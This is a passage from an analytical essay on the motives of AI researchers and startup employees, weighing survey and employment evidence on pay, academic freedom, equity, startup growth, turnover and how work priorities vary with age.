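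Averages can also hide the views of the people AI companies most want to hire. Gelles and colleagues found that heavy users of computing were more likely to consider it important in leaving academia, and that the heaviest users among academics were the most worried about future access. Access to computers may not matter to a theorist, but a university may be the wrong place, at any salary, for someone who studies how to train very large models.

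The survey also predates ChatGPT. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate it would have grown more than a thousandfold since mid-2022. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, and academia produced none that the research group Epoch AI could identify.

Academics' computing resources look small next to those of companies. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that a typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most respondents said they would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware. Access is also very uneven. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 15 of the 229 language technology researchers who answered a question about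 their GPUs had access to 86 percent of all the GPUs reported.

Researchers may want more computing power without being willing to change employers to get it, and neither survey measured that willingness. But as the gap in computing power between companies and universities widens, a researcher who cared only moderately about it could have stayed at a university in 2022 and might leave now with the same preferences. The gap in top pay had been widening too, so repeating the CSET question would be more informative than guessing which gap has become more important.

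### What staying reveals about academic freedom

If pay is a strong attraction, researchers who stay in universities presumably get something valuable in return. The obvious possibility is academic freedom, meaning the freedom to choose their own questions and publish the answers. This is hard to test because employment records don't show the offers people turned down. For example, if three professors each earn $150,000, the records don't show whether any of them rejected a higher salary at a company.

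| Professor | Company's offer | Decision | Value of what the university offers besides pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $250,000 | Stays | At least $100,000 a year |
| B | $400,000 | Leaves | At most $250,000 a year |
| C | None | Stays | Unknown |

Professors A and C look identical in the records, although only A gave anything up. Applying the 63 percent average raise to everyone who stayed would imply that both sacrificed $94,500 a year to remain in academia, a figure that is too low for A and doesn't apply to C.

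The pay of researchers who leave for companies is also a poor guide to what those who stay could have earned. Companies make their best offers to people whose skills they can use, and Boudou argues in a study of scientists' careers that those who would be most productive in academia may not be the most productive in industry. A brilliant theorist might be worth little to a company that needs someone to meet product deadlines. Researchers who would move for the least extra pay are also more likely to leave, so the choices of those who left show little about how much companies would have to pay the rest.

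Even A's $100,000 reflects more than the value of freedom, because tenure, teaching, location and anything else that differs between the jobs also affect it. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), one New York University academic said he had received many offers from industry but put his university commitments first because a responsible future for AI depends on educating thoughtful practitioners and researchers. That reason is closer to mission than to freedom, and his salary would not show which of the two motivated him.

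Academic freedom is also worth less to researchers who lack the computing power to use it. A professor with four GPUs may study anything but can't train a model that competes with a company's. *Choose Your Weapon* (2023), an essay by two tenured AI professors, describes colleagues who doubt that they can still do meaningful research. The two professors see plenty of opportunities themselves, having built their careers on AI in video games, a niche they found early. Academic freedom has also kept most of its value for a respondent to Gelles and colleagues who deliberately chose projects that needed little computing and saw "several lifetimes worth" of them.

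Some researchers work for a university and a company at the same time. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, while the share among scientists overall barely changed. These figures leave out most consulting, so the true numbers are probably higher. Fortune reports that before ChatGPT, many leading company laboratories let established academics keep a university post at least part-time. Researchers who do this evidently want something from each employer, but if the company offers both a salary and the use of its computers, it is as hard to tell why they took the second job as why others left academia.

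### Where new PhDs have gone since 2021

The earnings records end in 2021, before the competition for AI staff that followed ChatGPT. Newer data cover only new graduates and do not include pay. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, and, surprisingly, all of the growth went to academia.

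The number of new PhDs going to industry appears to have stayed flat between 2022 and 2024, although Stanford HAI describes the share as flat. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026) puts industry's share at 77 percent in 2022 and 62.75 percent in 2024, when academia took 31.59 percent. The total number of new PhDs grew by 22 percent over those two years, so about as many went to industry in 2024 as in 2022.

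Graduates may have begun to value academic life more, but a limit on company hiring would produce the same numbers. If companies had only 77 openings in each year, the additional graduates would have had to go elsewhere, whatever they preferred. Academic jobs soon after a PhD are also often temporary, so some of these graduates may be waiting for a company job. To tell reluctant academics from willing ones, researchers would need to know who applied to companies and who received offers.

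The figures are somewhat uncertain. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) names the Taulbee Survey of university departments as the main source on where computing PhDs go, and on average 73 percent of the American institutions it approaches respond. The supply of graduates may also shrink soon. The Computing Research Association, which runs the survey, reports that computer science doctorates recently reached a record number but that new enrolments fell by 15 percent in 2025. If fewer people earn PhDs while companies keep hiring as many, the academic share will drop again even if graduates' preferences stay the same.

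## Who joins a startup early, and for what

Scientists and engineers who leave academia can usually get better pay, equipment and job security at a large technology firm than at a startup with twenty employees. Even so, some very able people become joiners, early startup employees who are not founders. They may like the work, hope their shares will make them rich, or want to learn how to start a company themselves.

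### Preferences recorded before the first job

People who already work at a startup may say they value freedom because they have come to enjoy it there. Roach and Sauermann (2022) avoided this problem in *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?* In 2010 or 2013, before the students entered the job market, they asked science and engineering PhD students at 39 leading American research universities what they wanted from a job. They surveyed the students again after they had found jobs and used LinkedIn profiles to fill gaps. The main analysis follows 2,394 people whose first industry job was in research and development (R&D).

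An employer counted as an early-stage startup if it was at most five years old and had at most 50 employees. About 12 percent of the graduates joined one. As students, all the graduates had rated how attractive they found R&D jobs in startups and in established firms, leaving aside whether the jobs were available.

| Preference as a student | Share of sample | Share of this group who joined a startup | Share of all startup employees |
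|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to found a company | 4% | 27% | 10% |
| Preferred a startup, without intending to found one | 8% | 24% | 15% |
| Liked both equally | 42% | 11% | 41% |
| Preferred an established firm | 37% | 8% | 24% |
| Liked neither | 10% | 12% | 10% |

People who preferred startups were three times as likely to join one as people who preferred established firms. But only a quarter of startup employees had preferred startups, and nearly as many had preferred an established firm. Working at a startup is therefore weak evidence that someone had wanted to work at one.

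Students drawn to startups cared more about autonomy and about turning research into products, and less about pay, than students who preferred established firms. The people who actually joined startups differed less from those who joined established firms. As students, the two groups had rated the importance of pay at an average of 4.05 and 4.11 out of 5, respectively.

### Who applied and who had a choice

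Roach and Sauermann used the ranking of a person's PhD department as a rough measure of ability. About 18 percent of graduates from the top quarter of departments joined startups, twice the share from the bottom quarter. The predicted chance of joining a startup was 30 percent for top-quarter graduates who had wanted startup work and 6 percent for bottom-quarter graduates who had preferred an established firm. Results were similar when the measure of ability also included publications, patents and awards.

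The second survey asked 1,371 of the graduates about their job search. Preferences strongly affected who applied to startups. Of those who had preferred startups, 58 percent applied to them, compared with 40 percent of those who had preferred established firms. Department rank made no significant difference to who applied, but it did affect who received an offer, as enough able people wanted startup work for startups to be selective.

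Of the 402 people who received a startup offer, about 184 took a startup job. Roach and Sauermann looked separately at 282 people who had offers from both a startup and an established firm, to see whether people who joined startups were turning down alternatives. Only 26 percent of the 282, about 73 people, chose the startup. Graduates of higher-ranked departments were more likely to choose it, which is good evidence that some able people turn down established firms.

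These figures also imply that about 110 of the 184 people who joined startups had no offer from an established firm. Some had never applied to one, perhaps because they were set on a startup, and others had applied without success. Most of the 184 had therefore not turned down a specific, better-paid job.

Immigration rules also affected who joined. Foreign-born students were more likely than others to prefer startups, but people who needed a work visa were less likely to work at one.

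### Lower pay, especially for the most able

Startup employees earned about 17 percent less in their first year than comparable people at established firms. Roach and Sauermann kept this figure in the published version of their paper, *Can Technology Startups Hire Talented Early Employees?* (2023). It comes from an estimate of −0.169 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to 15.5 percent. The table shows predicted starting pay, including bonuses but not equity.

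| Rank of PhD department | Established firm | Startup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | $117,151 | $93,075 | $24,076 (20.6%) |
| Middle half | $107,410 | $91,945 | $15,465 (14.4%) |
| Bottom quarter | $98,505 | $86,040 | $12,465 (12.7%) |

Established firms paid much more for graduates of better departments, while startups paid only slightly more, so the most able people gave up the most salary by joining a startup. Roach and Sauermann interpret the gap as a compensating differential, meaning that people accepted lower pay in return for the non-monetary benefits of startup work. Startup employees did report more autonomy, more advanced projects and more intellectual challenge, though fewer resources for their research.

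The graduates had correctly expected startups to pay less. As students, they thought they would start on about $79,000 at a startup and $94,100 at an established firm, a gap of 16 percent. People who had started at startups still earned less after at least five years in industry.

Their stated reasons for choosing the job fit this interpretation. Startup employees had about 70 percent lower odds of calling higher pay a very important reason, and nearly twice the odds of naming cutting-edge projects. They named career advancement about as often as everyone else.

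The answer about pay is limited evidence of how much startup joiners care about money, because someone who takes the worse-paid of two jobs can hardly give higher pay as the reason. Among people who had offers from both startups and established firms, those who chose the established firm had more than five times the odds of naming higher pay as very important, and the same was true of job security. Pay therefore seems to have kept many people out of startups, even if it doesn't explain why others joined.

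### Whether lower pay means a sacrifice

A salary gap overstates what people gave up if they also received valuable equity. Three-quarters of startup employees had shares or options, compared with 41 percent of employees at established firms, but Roach and Sauermann did not record what the equity was worth.

A top-quarter graduate who gives up $24,076 a year loses about $96,000 in salary over four years. Suppose her options will pay $1 million if the startup succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is 10 percent, the options are worth $100,000 on average, which is more than the salary she lost. If the chance is 2 percent, they are worth $20,000, and she is $76,000 worse off on average. But if she thought the chance was 10 percent when she took the job, she misjudged the odds and did not knowingly give up money for interesting work.

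Roach and Sauermann give several reasons to doubt that equity is the main attraction. Early employees receive much smaller stakes than founders, and most startup equity ends up worthless. Startup employees with equity earned no less than those without it, which suggests that equity was not replacing salary. In Aran and Murciano-Goroff's survey of American workers with science and engineering degrees, only 10 percent saw startup equity mainly as financial compensation, while 30 percent saw it as a lottery ticket and 25 percent as a way to align employees' interests with the firm's. Roach said in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Top scientists, engineers choose startups over tech behemoths* that stock options were probably not the reason people joined.

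These arguments are not conclusive. People buy lottery tickets because they want money, so the 30 percent could be evidence of a financial motive. Startups with more funding may offer both equity and higher salaries, which would hide any trade-off. A low average return doesn't show that joiners expected a low return. About two-thirds of startup employees called the promise of the startup's idea a very important reason for joining, but an idea can seem promising because it is interesting or because it might make the shares valuable. Roach and Sauermann accept that some people may have joined hoping to become wealthy.

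Some joiners also wanted to prepare to start a company of their own. Among startup employees who had intended as students to found a company, 63 percent said that learning about entrepreneurship was an important reason for working at a startup. That compares with 35 percent of those who had preferred startups without intending to found one, and 20 percent of those who had preferred established firms. The first group appears to have had only 19 people, judging from its percentages. They may have accepted low pay in exchange for training, although people start companies for independence as well as money.

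### Startups that pay as much as large firms

Some startups pay more than established firms. Kim (2018), in *Is there a startup wage premium?*, studied 2,064 undergraduates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who took private-sector jobs between 2006 and 2014. Those who joined startups backed by venture capital or similar early investors had salaries roughly 10 percent higher than those who joined established firms. Startups without such backing generally paid less than both.

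Kim then used a second survey to compare different offers to the same person, as Stern had done with biologists. The premium disappeared, and offers from venture-backed startups were about 6 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Kim concluded that these startups pay competitive salaries and attract able graduates who would be paid well anywhere.

The estimate is imprecise, however. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a discount of about 16 percent to a premium of about 4 percent, which is consistent with both equal pay and a gap close to the one Roach and Sauermann found. Kim left out equity because nobody could value it reliably at the time of an offer. Including it would probably make the startup offers look better.

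A well-funded AI startup resembles the venture-backed firms Kim studied more than the typical company in Roach and Sauermann's study, so its early employees may have given up little or no salary.

In the wider workforce, ability bias can make startup jobs look worse than they are. The Chazen Institute's *The Startup Pay Premium* reports that young firms pay about 25 percent less on average, but that their low-paid workers tend to earn little at other employers too. The brief describes a hidden pay premium at startups that compensates workers for the risk.

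Job choices can also change quickly. In Kim's data, the share of MIT graduates joining venture-backed startups rose from under 2 percent in 2006 to about 14 percent in 2014, while the share entering finance fell from 30 to 5 percent. Venture investment surged and a financial crisis occurred during this period, so graduates' options changed a great deal, whether or not their tastes did.

### Less concern about job security

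Sauermann, whose example of two workers and two jobs appeared in the first section, tested for sorting among 10,585 American R&D employees using a 2003 government survey. He defined startups slightly more broadly, as new businesses with fewer than 100 employees. Respondents rated the importance of five job attributes from 1 to 4.

| Attribute | Startups | Large established firms |
|---|---|---|
| Job security | 3.28 | 3.55 |
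| Salary | 3.48 | 3.57 |
| Independence | 3.53 | 3.48 |
| Responsibility | 3.34 | 3.28 |
| Intellectual challenge | 3.71 | 3.63 |

The only large difference in motives between startup employees and those at large established firms is in how much they value job security. After adjusting for education, field and other characteristics, Sauermann estimated that 41 percent of startup employees considered security very important, compared with 59 percent at the established firms. Startup employees also cared slightly less about salary and slightly more about independence and responsibility. The difference in how much they valued intellectual challenge was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

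Sauermann surveyed people already in their jobs, so the work could have shaped their answers. But the gap in concern about security was already 16 percentage points among people hired within the previous two years, compared with 20 points among those who had been there longer. Most of the gap therefore probably arose because people with different levels of concern about security took different jobs.

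Startup employees rated salary as less important than employees of large established firms did, but their average salary was about the same. Their salaries were more spread out, with lower ones at the bottom and higher ones at the top.

Sauermann also found that employees of large established firms had applied for about 30 percent fewer patents over five years than comparable startup employees. Accounting for the five motives reduced the gap to about 20 percent. Nearly all of this reduction came from startup employees' weaker concern for security. Interest in independence and intellectual challenge also predicted more patents, but these motives differed too little between the two groups to explain much of the gap.

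Sauermann suggests that people who worry less about failure choose riskier and more inventive projects. But the average startup employee had been in the job for only 1.7 years, so many of the patent applications probably came from earlier jobs. The result may therefore reflect whom startups hire more than what those people achieve there.

Willingness to take risks is also hard to classify as a non-monetary motive, because it makes both an insecure job and uncertain equity more acceptable. Roach and Sauermann asked students to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50 percent chance of $2,000. Those who leaned towards the gamble were more likely to join a startup later. They may have cared as much about money as their classmates but been more comfortable with uncertainty.

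### The influence of colleagues

Colleagues can change what people consider a realistic career. In *Workplace Peers and Entrepreneurship*, Nanda and Sørensen (2010) used Danish employment records to show that people were more likely to become entrepreneurs if their co-workers had been entrepreneurs. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Are Some Geographic Areas So Entrepreneurial?* (2009) reports that this held even when those co-workers may have returned to ordinary jobs because their ventures had failed. Sørensen suggests that meeting such people makes founding a company seem less crazy and shows that the worst outcome may be returning to one's old position.

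Colleagues' influence was strongest for people whose parents had not been entrepreneurs. That fits the idea that colleagues provide information or an example that children of entrepreneurs already had at home. Someone could therefore move towards entrepreneurship because the risk now looked smaller, without caring less about money or more about freedom.

People who already want to found a company may seek out workplaces full of former founders, which makes it hard to tell whether their colleagues influenced them. *With a Little Help from My Random Friends* largely avoids this problem because Harvard Business School assigns students to their first-year sections. Sections with more former entrepreneurs produced fewer founders. The whole decrease came from unsuccessful ventures, which suggests that experienced classmates talked people out of bad ideas.

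Both studies concern founders, and the evidence on people who join startups is thinner. In Roach and Sauermann's data, students were more likely to prefer startups if their laboratory encouraged startup careers or their adviser had founded a company. But neither predicted who actually joined a startup once the researchers accounted for the students' preferences and other characteristics. The laboratory may have shaped the preference, or students who already liked startups may have chosen that kind of laboratory.

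### Startup work and social purpose

Being drawn to startup work is different from believing in a company's mission. Roach describes the attraction as helping to create something new, and says that being employee number 20 means more to some people than being employee number 2,000. A startup that sells advertising software can offer both of those things, but someone devoted to curing a disease might prefer a large drug company with better laboratories.

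These studies contain little evidence about mission in the strict sense of an employer's social purpose. Roach and Sauermann did not include it among the job attributes they asked students to rate. The survey Sauermann used included contributing to society as a motive, but he reports only that it was unrelated to patenting.

The closest evidence is Kim's finding that MIT graduates who gave more weight to an "opportunity for impact" were more likely to join venture-backed startups. But "impact" could mean improving the world or writing code that a small company depends on. The graduates also answered after choosing their jobs, when they may have wanted to justify the choice.

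Suppose two engineers join a 20-person AI company, one because she believes in its stated purpose and the other because she likes small teams. If the company grows to 2,000 people and keeps its purpose, only the first engineer still has what she came for.

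## How motives change as a startup grows

The staff of a growing company can come to care more about money overall even if no individual employee does. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 80 of whom put its mission before pay. It then hires 900 more, 450 of whom do the same. The share who put mission first falls from 80 to 53 percent without anyone changing their priorities. The same fall could occur if long-serving employees changed their minds, or if the most committed ones left.

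As a startup grows, hiring is likely to change its employees' mix of motives somewhat. Only about one in eight of the PhD students in Roach and Sauermann's survey preferred startups or intended to found one. A firm with a dozen jobs can fill them all with such people, but one with 5,000 probably has to hire others too.

### Love, work and money in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied what founders thought would keep their employees, and what happened when a company's leaders changed their view. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes young Silicon Valley firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. Each firm had at least 10 employees when researchers first visited in 1994 or 1995, and the typical firm was six years old.

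The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive about the model at the time of the visit. The founders and chief executives described three ways of attaching employees to a firm. Some founders relied on "love", a family-like bond with the company. Others relied on "work", meaning interesting problems at the technological frontier, and expected employees to be loyal to a project rather than to the firm. A third group relied on "money" and saw employment as a simple exchange of labour for pay.

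Almost all the founders thought pay helped to keep staff, so the researchers recorded whichever attachment seemed to dominate. When a founder gave no clear priority, the researchers recorded "work", which may have made reliance on interesting work look more common than it was.

None of the three is mission in the strict sense. Love comes closest, but people can feel they belong at a company without thinking its products benefit society. The answers are also founders' beliefs about their employees, who might have given different reasons for staying.

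Baron and colleagues classified firms by attachment, how the firm selected employees and how it controlled their work, and found five common models. The classification depends somewhat on the sample, since *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) had found only four among the project's first 100 firms. The table covers 94 firms and counts a firm under a model if it differed from it in at most one respect.

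| Model | Attachment | Selection | Control | Founders | Later chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 34% | 23% |
| Commitment | Love | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture | 13% | 11% |
| Star | Work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 10% | 5% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 6% | 4% |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal rules | 5% | 24% |
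| No clear model | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 32% | 32% |

Bureaucracy became much more common as the firms aged, while the model that relied on money remained rare. Ten of the 32 firms founded on the engineering model had become bureaucracies. The two models differ only in how a firm controls work. The leaders of these ten firms still hired on the same basis and expected interesting work to keep people, but now relied on formal rules to direct that work. An engineer who valued autonomy could lose it even if the company put no more emphasis on pay.

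### Turnover when the model changed

For 1991 to 1995, 101 of the firms provided usable figures on turnover, the share of employees who leave in a year. It averaged 13 percent. Baron and colleagues counted how many of the three dimensions (attachment, selection and control) differed between the founder's model and the later chief executive's. Their simplest estimate was:

square root of turnover (in percent) = 2.594 + 0.660 × number of dimensions changed

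Squaring the result gives the turnover rate of a typical firm. The last column of the table shows what share of an original group of employees would remain after four years at that rate.

| Dimensions changed | Annual turnover | Still there after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 76% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 64% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 51% |
| 3 | 20.9% | 39% |

The predicted difference between no change and a complete change is therefore about 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues give it as 3.92 points because they squared the difference between the two square roots instead of squaring each root before subtracting.

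Firms that changed their model still had higher turnover after accounting for size, age, industry and changes of chief executive. Appointing a new chief executive had no clear effect of its own. Turnover after a change of model was, if anything, slightly higher when the first chief executive was still in charge. Founders usually make the original, unwritten bargain with employees, so employees may be more resentful when a founder breaks it.

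Some changes seem to have been more disruptive than others. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), Hannan says that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. The evidence for this danger is thin, because only one firm in the detailed turnover analysis had moved from the star model to bureaucracy, and none had moved from the commitment model to bureaucracy.

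Baron and colleagues had no records of which employees left, but they knew how long the remaining staff had worked at each firm. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years was about 5 points lower. These differences remained after they adjusted for recent turnover, which suggests that long-serving employees were the most likely to leave. The mix of motives could therefore have changed as new recruits arrived and veterans left.

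The researchers could not tell when each firm changed its model, so some may have changed it because people were already leaving. They found no founder or chief executive who described changing it for that reason. They think early employees left because they were disenchanted with what the company had become.

Employees may also have had a financial reason to leave. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, tracked the project's firms until June 2001. Firms that changed their employment model were more likely to fail, and if they had gone public, their market value grew more slowly. Employees who held shares and saw trouble coming might have left because they were worried about their investment. The turnover figures don't separate these employees from those who left because they missed the old culture.

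### Better pay for later hires

Larger firms also pay higher salaries, which attracts people who would have turned down a small startup. Burton, Dahl and Sorenson (2018), in *Do Start-Ups Pay Less?*, measured the difference using Danish employment records from 1991 to 2006. They compared each new hire with two people who had joined a large, established firm in the same year. All three shared the same sex, birth year, education level and type of previous job, and had earned similar amounts the year before.

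The table converts their estimates into percentages. Each figure is the difference from starting pay at a firm that had at least 250 employees and was at least nine years old.

| Employees | Firm aged 1–2 years | Firm aged 3–4 years | Firm aged 9 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | −16.4% | −18.5% | −17.5% |
| 11–49 | −4.5% | −5.9% | −6.9% |
| 50–249 | −0.6% | −1.3% | −1.9% |
| 250 or more | +9.9% | +4.2% | Comparison group |

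Pay depended much more on a firm's size than on its age. The smallest firms paid about a sixth less whether they were new or old, and among firms with more than ten employees, the young ones paid slightly more than the old ones. *Startup Employees Take a Hit Financially* (Burton, Canales and colleagues, 2021) puts the first-year gap between a startup with a dozen employees and one with more than 50 at about 4 percent, which matches the difference between the second and third rows for the youngest firms.

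An engineer who refuses any pay cut would therefore have good reason to reject a ten-person startup but accept a job there once it has 300 employees. The company would gain an employee who cares more about salary simply because it had begun to pay better. But the Danish study compared different firms instead of following the same ones as they grew, and it included no data on motives.

Their results may also not hold everywhere. *Does working at a start-up pay off?* (2021) describes the international evidence on startup pay as ambiguous, with some studies finding lower pay at startups and others finding higher pay, particularly at very successful ones. Danish firms rarely paid staff in shares during this period because the tax rules made shares unattractive. Salaries and bonuses therefore made up nearly all of a Danish employee's earnings, which is far from true at an American AI company.

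### What early employees earned later

Accepting a low starting salary could still make financial sense if it led to higher pay later. Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?* by following Danish workers for ten years after they changed employers. They defined startups as firms no more than four years old and kept counting people as startup hires even after they left.

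Startup hires earned about 17 percent less over the decade than people hired by older firms. The gap was 8 percent when they were compared with closely matched people at large, established firms, so about half of the original gap reflected differences in who joined. People hired before the startup had 50 employees earned about 10 percent less than their matches, while those hired later earned about 2 percent more, or 4 percent more by a second method.

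Time out of work accounted for about 80 percent of the early employees' earnings shortfall. Startups often fail, and people who lost their jobs missed wages and then tended to earn less in their next job. Early employees also tended to move between small firms and seldom joined the larger employers that paid more.

In Denmark, early startup employees earned only modestly more even when their startup succeeded. About 3 percent of them stayed at a startup that grew large, and this group earned around 2 percent more than comparable people at large, established firms. People who joined a startup after it had succeeded, and then stayed, earned 4.5 percent more.

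Equity can make a startup's early employees far richer than people who join later on higher salaries, as it did at Anthropic. Comparing only their salaries would wrongly suggest that the early employees had given up money.

Sorenson and colleagues suggest that some early employees may learn to enjoy startup life only after joining, and then happily accept lower pay. Their motives would then have changed. But the researchers also note that people may misjudge how much a startup job will cost them, or may take it because they have no other offer. All three explanations predict the same low earnings, so telling them apart would require asking people what they wanted before they joined and again some years later.

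### After a sale or a stock market listing

A startup can also change suddenly, when a large firm buys it. Its employees then get a new employer, usually without having any say. Kim (2020), who also studied the MIT graduates in the previous section, used US Census Bureau data on high-tech acquisitions and found that these employees left at a higher rate than the buyer's ordinary recruits.

Kim attributes this to the fact that acquired workers didn't choose their new employer. Someone who applies to a large company has presumably decided that it suits them, whereas someone who joined a 30-person startup may have been trying to avoid large companies. His evidence supports this kind of mismatch as one cause of the departures. He also finds that firms that buy many startups learn to keep more of the people they acquire, so at least some departures seem avoidable.

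*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), by the economist Shai Bernstein, found that firms lost skilled inventors after listing on the stock market, and that the inventors who stayed produced less valuable work. The firms also attracted new inventors. The paper compares firms that listed with firms that filed to list and then withdrew. Because firms that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, it uses stock market swings shortly after filing to isolate the effect of listing. These swings affect whether a firm goes ahead but have little to do with its quality.

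A stock market listing lets employees sell their shares. One biotechnology founder told the Stanford researchers he had worried that his staff, who had worked towards the listing for six years, would lose motivation once they could sell. The company was looking for a new goal, because steady growth of 25 to 30 percent a year was not a target that excited people.

In the Stanford data, however, turnover tended to be lower the longer a company had been public. Employees may have been waiting for more of their options to vest. More than 85 percent of the observations of public companies came from the first four years after going public, so many employees may still have had unvested options that they would lose by leaving.

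### Lost autonomy or cashed-out equity

When a startup is sold or goes public, new rules and large payouts often arrive at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which causes people to leave. If lost autonomy alone drove departures, they should begin when the work changes and include people who own few shares. If money alone drove them, they should cluster around the dates when shares vest or can first be sold, and the people with the largest payouts should be the most likely to leave.

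Money and frustration with a growing company can also together determine when an engineer leaves. Suppose an engineer dislikes her company's new procedures so much that she would give up $60,000 a year to escape them. She has found an equally well-paid job elsewhere, but she will lose $200,000 in shares if she leaves within the next two years. Avoiding the procedures for those two years is worth $120,000 to her, which is less than the shares, so she waits and resigns the week after they vest. She leaves because of the procedures, and the shares only delay her resignation, although the timing makes it look as if she had only ever been there for the money.

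A payout can also let people act on preferences they already had, such as a taste for interesting work. Someone with a mortgage and no savings may put up with a dull job, but may leave to start a company or do unpaid research once they have $5 million.

Neither Kim's comparison nor Bernstein's can fully separate these explanations. Unlike ordinary recruits, acquired employees did not choose their new employer, and they often received a payout too. A better test would compare colleagues who did the same work under the same new rules but had very different amounts of vested equity because they started at different times. If they left at similar rates, the payout would probably not be the main cause.

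### New hires at AI companies

AI companies have gone through these changes unusually fast. Anthropic started in 2021 and had roughly 5,300 employees when it went public in November 2026. Even if all of the 400 or so early hires with the largest fortunes joined purely for the mission, they made up less than 8 percent of the staff.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, published in the summer of 2026, reported Dario Amodei's concern about motives, mentioned in the first section. The concern was specifically about new people coming to Anthropic. The report is an unnamed source's account of a chief executive's impression of other people's motives, not a measurement of them, and it doesn't include how many new hires he had in mind or how he could tell.

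The concern is still plausible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, the engineer Gergely Orosz responded that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI laboratory, so it is strange for the company to complain that people come for the pay. An employer that offers both high pay and a mission will attract people who want either. Its number of mission-driven employees may still be rising, as in the example at the start of this section, where their number rose from 80 to 530 while their share of the staff fell.

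Existing employees may also have come to care more about money without caring less about the mission. Axios reports that some researchers expect AI to automate more of their own work and think their skills will command such high pay for only a limited time. That would give them reason to seek more money now, even if they value the mission as much as ever. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that engineers with a great deal of equity very often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. But her clients have sought financial advice, so they probably worry about money more than most of their colleagues.

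Some people come to want less of what a small company offers. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup she had co-founded, saying that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused role. Within days she was reportedly returning to OpenAI, a much larger company. Her explanation concerned neither pay nor mission, but an outsider who knew only that she had left a startup for a richer employer could easily have assumed she moved for the money.

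An AI company could learn much more about how motives change by asking all new employees, in confidence, how much pay they would give up to work on its mission, and asking them again every year. Comparing the first answers of people hired in 2022 and 2026 would show whether the company was attracting people with different motives. Comparing each person's answers over time would show whether employees' motives changed after they joined, and comparing the answers of those who left and those who stayed would show whether the most committed were leaving. No AI company appears to have published such figures.

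## How motives change over a career

An engineer who joins a company at 25 may want different things from a job at 45, even if the company stays the same. Earlier sections described several differences by age, such as early-career IT workers valuing new technology more and researchers under 40 leaving universities more often. But these comparisons are between different people, so they don't show that anyone's priorities changed.

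### Age, generation and the times

Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that 60 percent of 25-year-old engineers put pay first, compared with 40 percent of 45-year-olds. People may care less about pay as they get older, or the 45-year-olds may belong to a generation that never cared much about it. Or the younger engineers may be worried about money because companies are hiring few beginners, and would answer differently in a year when companies hired more of them.

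Following the same people over time rules out a difference between generations as the explanation. If 60 percent of the 45-year-olds had put pay first in 2006, when they were 25, their priorities have changed. But the cause could be something that happened to everyone during those 20 years.

A new group of 25-year-olds helps, but can't settle the matter. If 60 percent of them put pay first in 2026, just as 25-year-olds did in 2006, ageing looks like the obvious explanation for the older group's change. The figures would be identical, however, if everyone had become 20 points less interested in pay since 2006 and the younger generation had started out 20 points more interested. The ambiguity arises because age always equals the survey year minus the birth year:

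−age = −survey year + birth year

Because age is the calendar year minus the year of birth, a one-point fall in a motive's score with each year of age produces the same data as a one-point fall with each calendar year combined with a one-point rise with each later year of birth. Researchers call this the age-period-cohort problem, and *Work values across generations* describes how it complicates popular claims about millennials and Generation Z. To separate the three effects, researchers have to assume something about at least one of them.

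Schröder (2023), in *Work Motivation Is Not Generational but Depends on Age and Period*, used data on 584,217 people in 113 countries over more than 30 years. The importance people gave to work rose and then fell with age, and it also tended to fall over time for people of all ages. His results concern how much work matters to people, not what they want from it, but they are still a reason to be sceptical of explanations that attribute young engineers' priorities to their generation.

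### Small differences by age

*Age and work-related motives* (Kooij, De Lange and colleagues, 2011) combined dozens of earlier studies of workers in general. The table gives its correlations as reported in *Motivation and Healthy Aging at Work* (Zacher, Sagha Zadeh and colleagues, 2021). The last column converts each correlation into the chance that a randomly chosen 50-year-old would score higher than a randomly chosen 30-year-old, so 50 percent would mean no difference. This conversion is rough and assumes that motives follow a bell curve and change steadily with age.

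| Motive | Correlation with age | How often the 50-year-old scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, such as interesting work and autonomy | +0.07 | 54% |
| Social | −0.02 (not significant) | 49% |
| Security | −0.08 | 45% |
| Extrinsic, such as pay | −0.10 | 44% |
| Growth, such as learning and advancement | −0.14 | 42% |

Kooij, De Lange and colleagues found that older workers cared slightly more about the work itself and slightly less about pay and growth, but the differences are so small that age is almost useless for guessing what a particular person wants. Older workers valued security more only in certain subgroups, although the researchers had predicted that its importance would rise with age.

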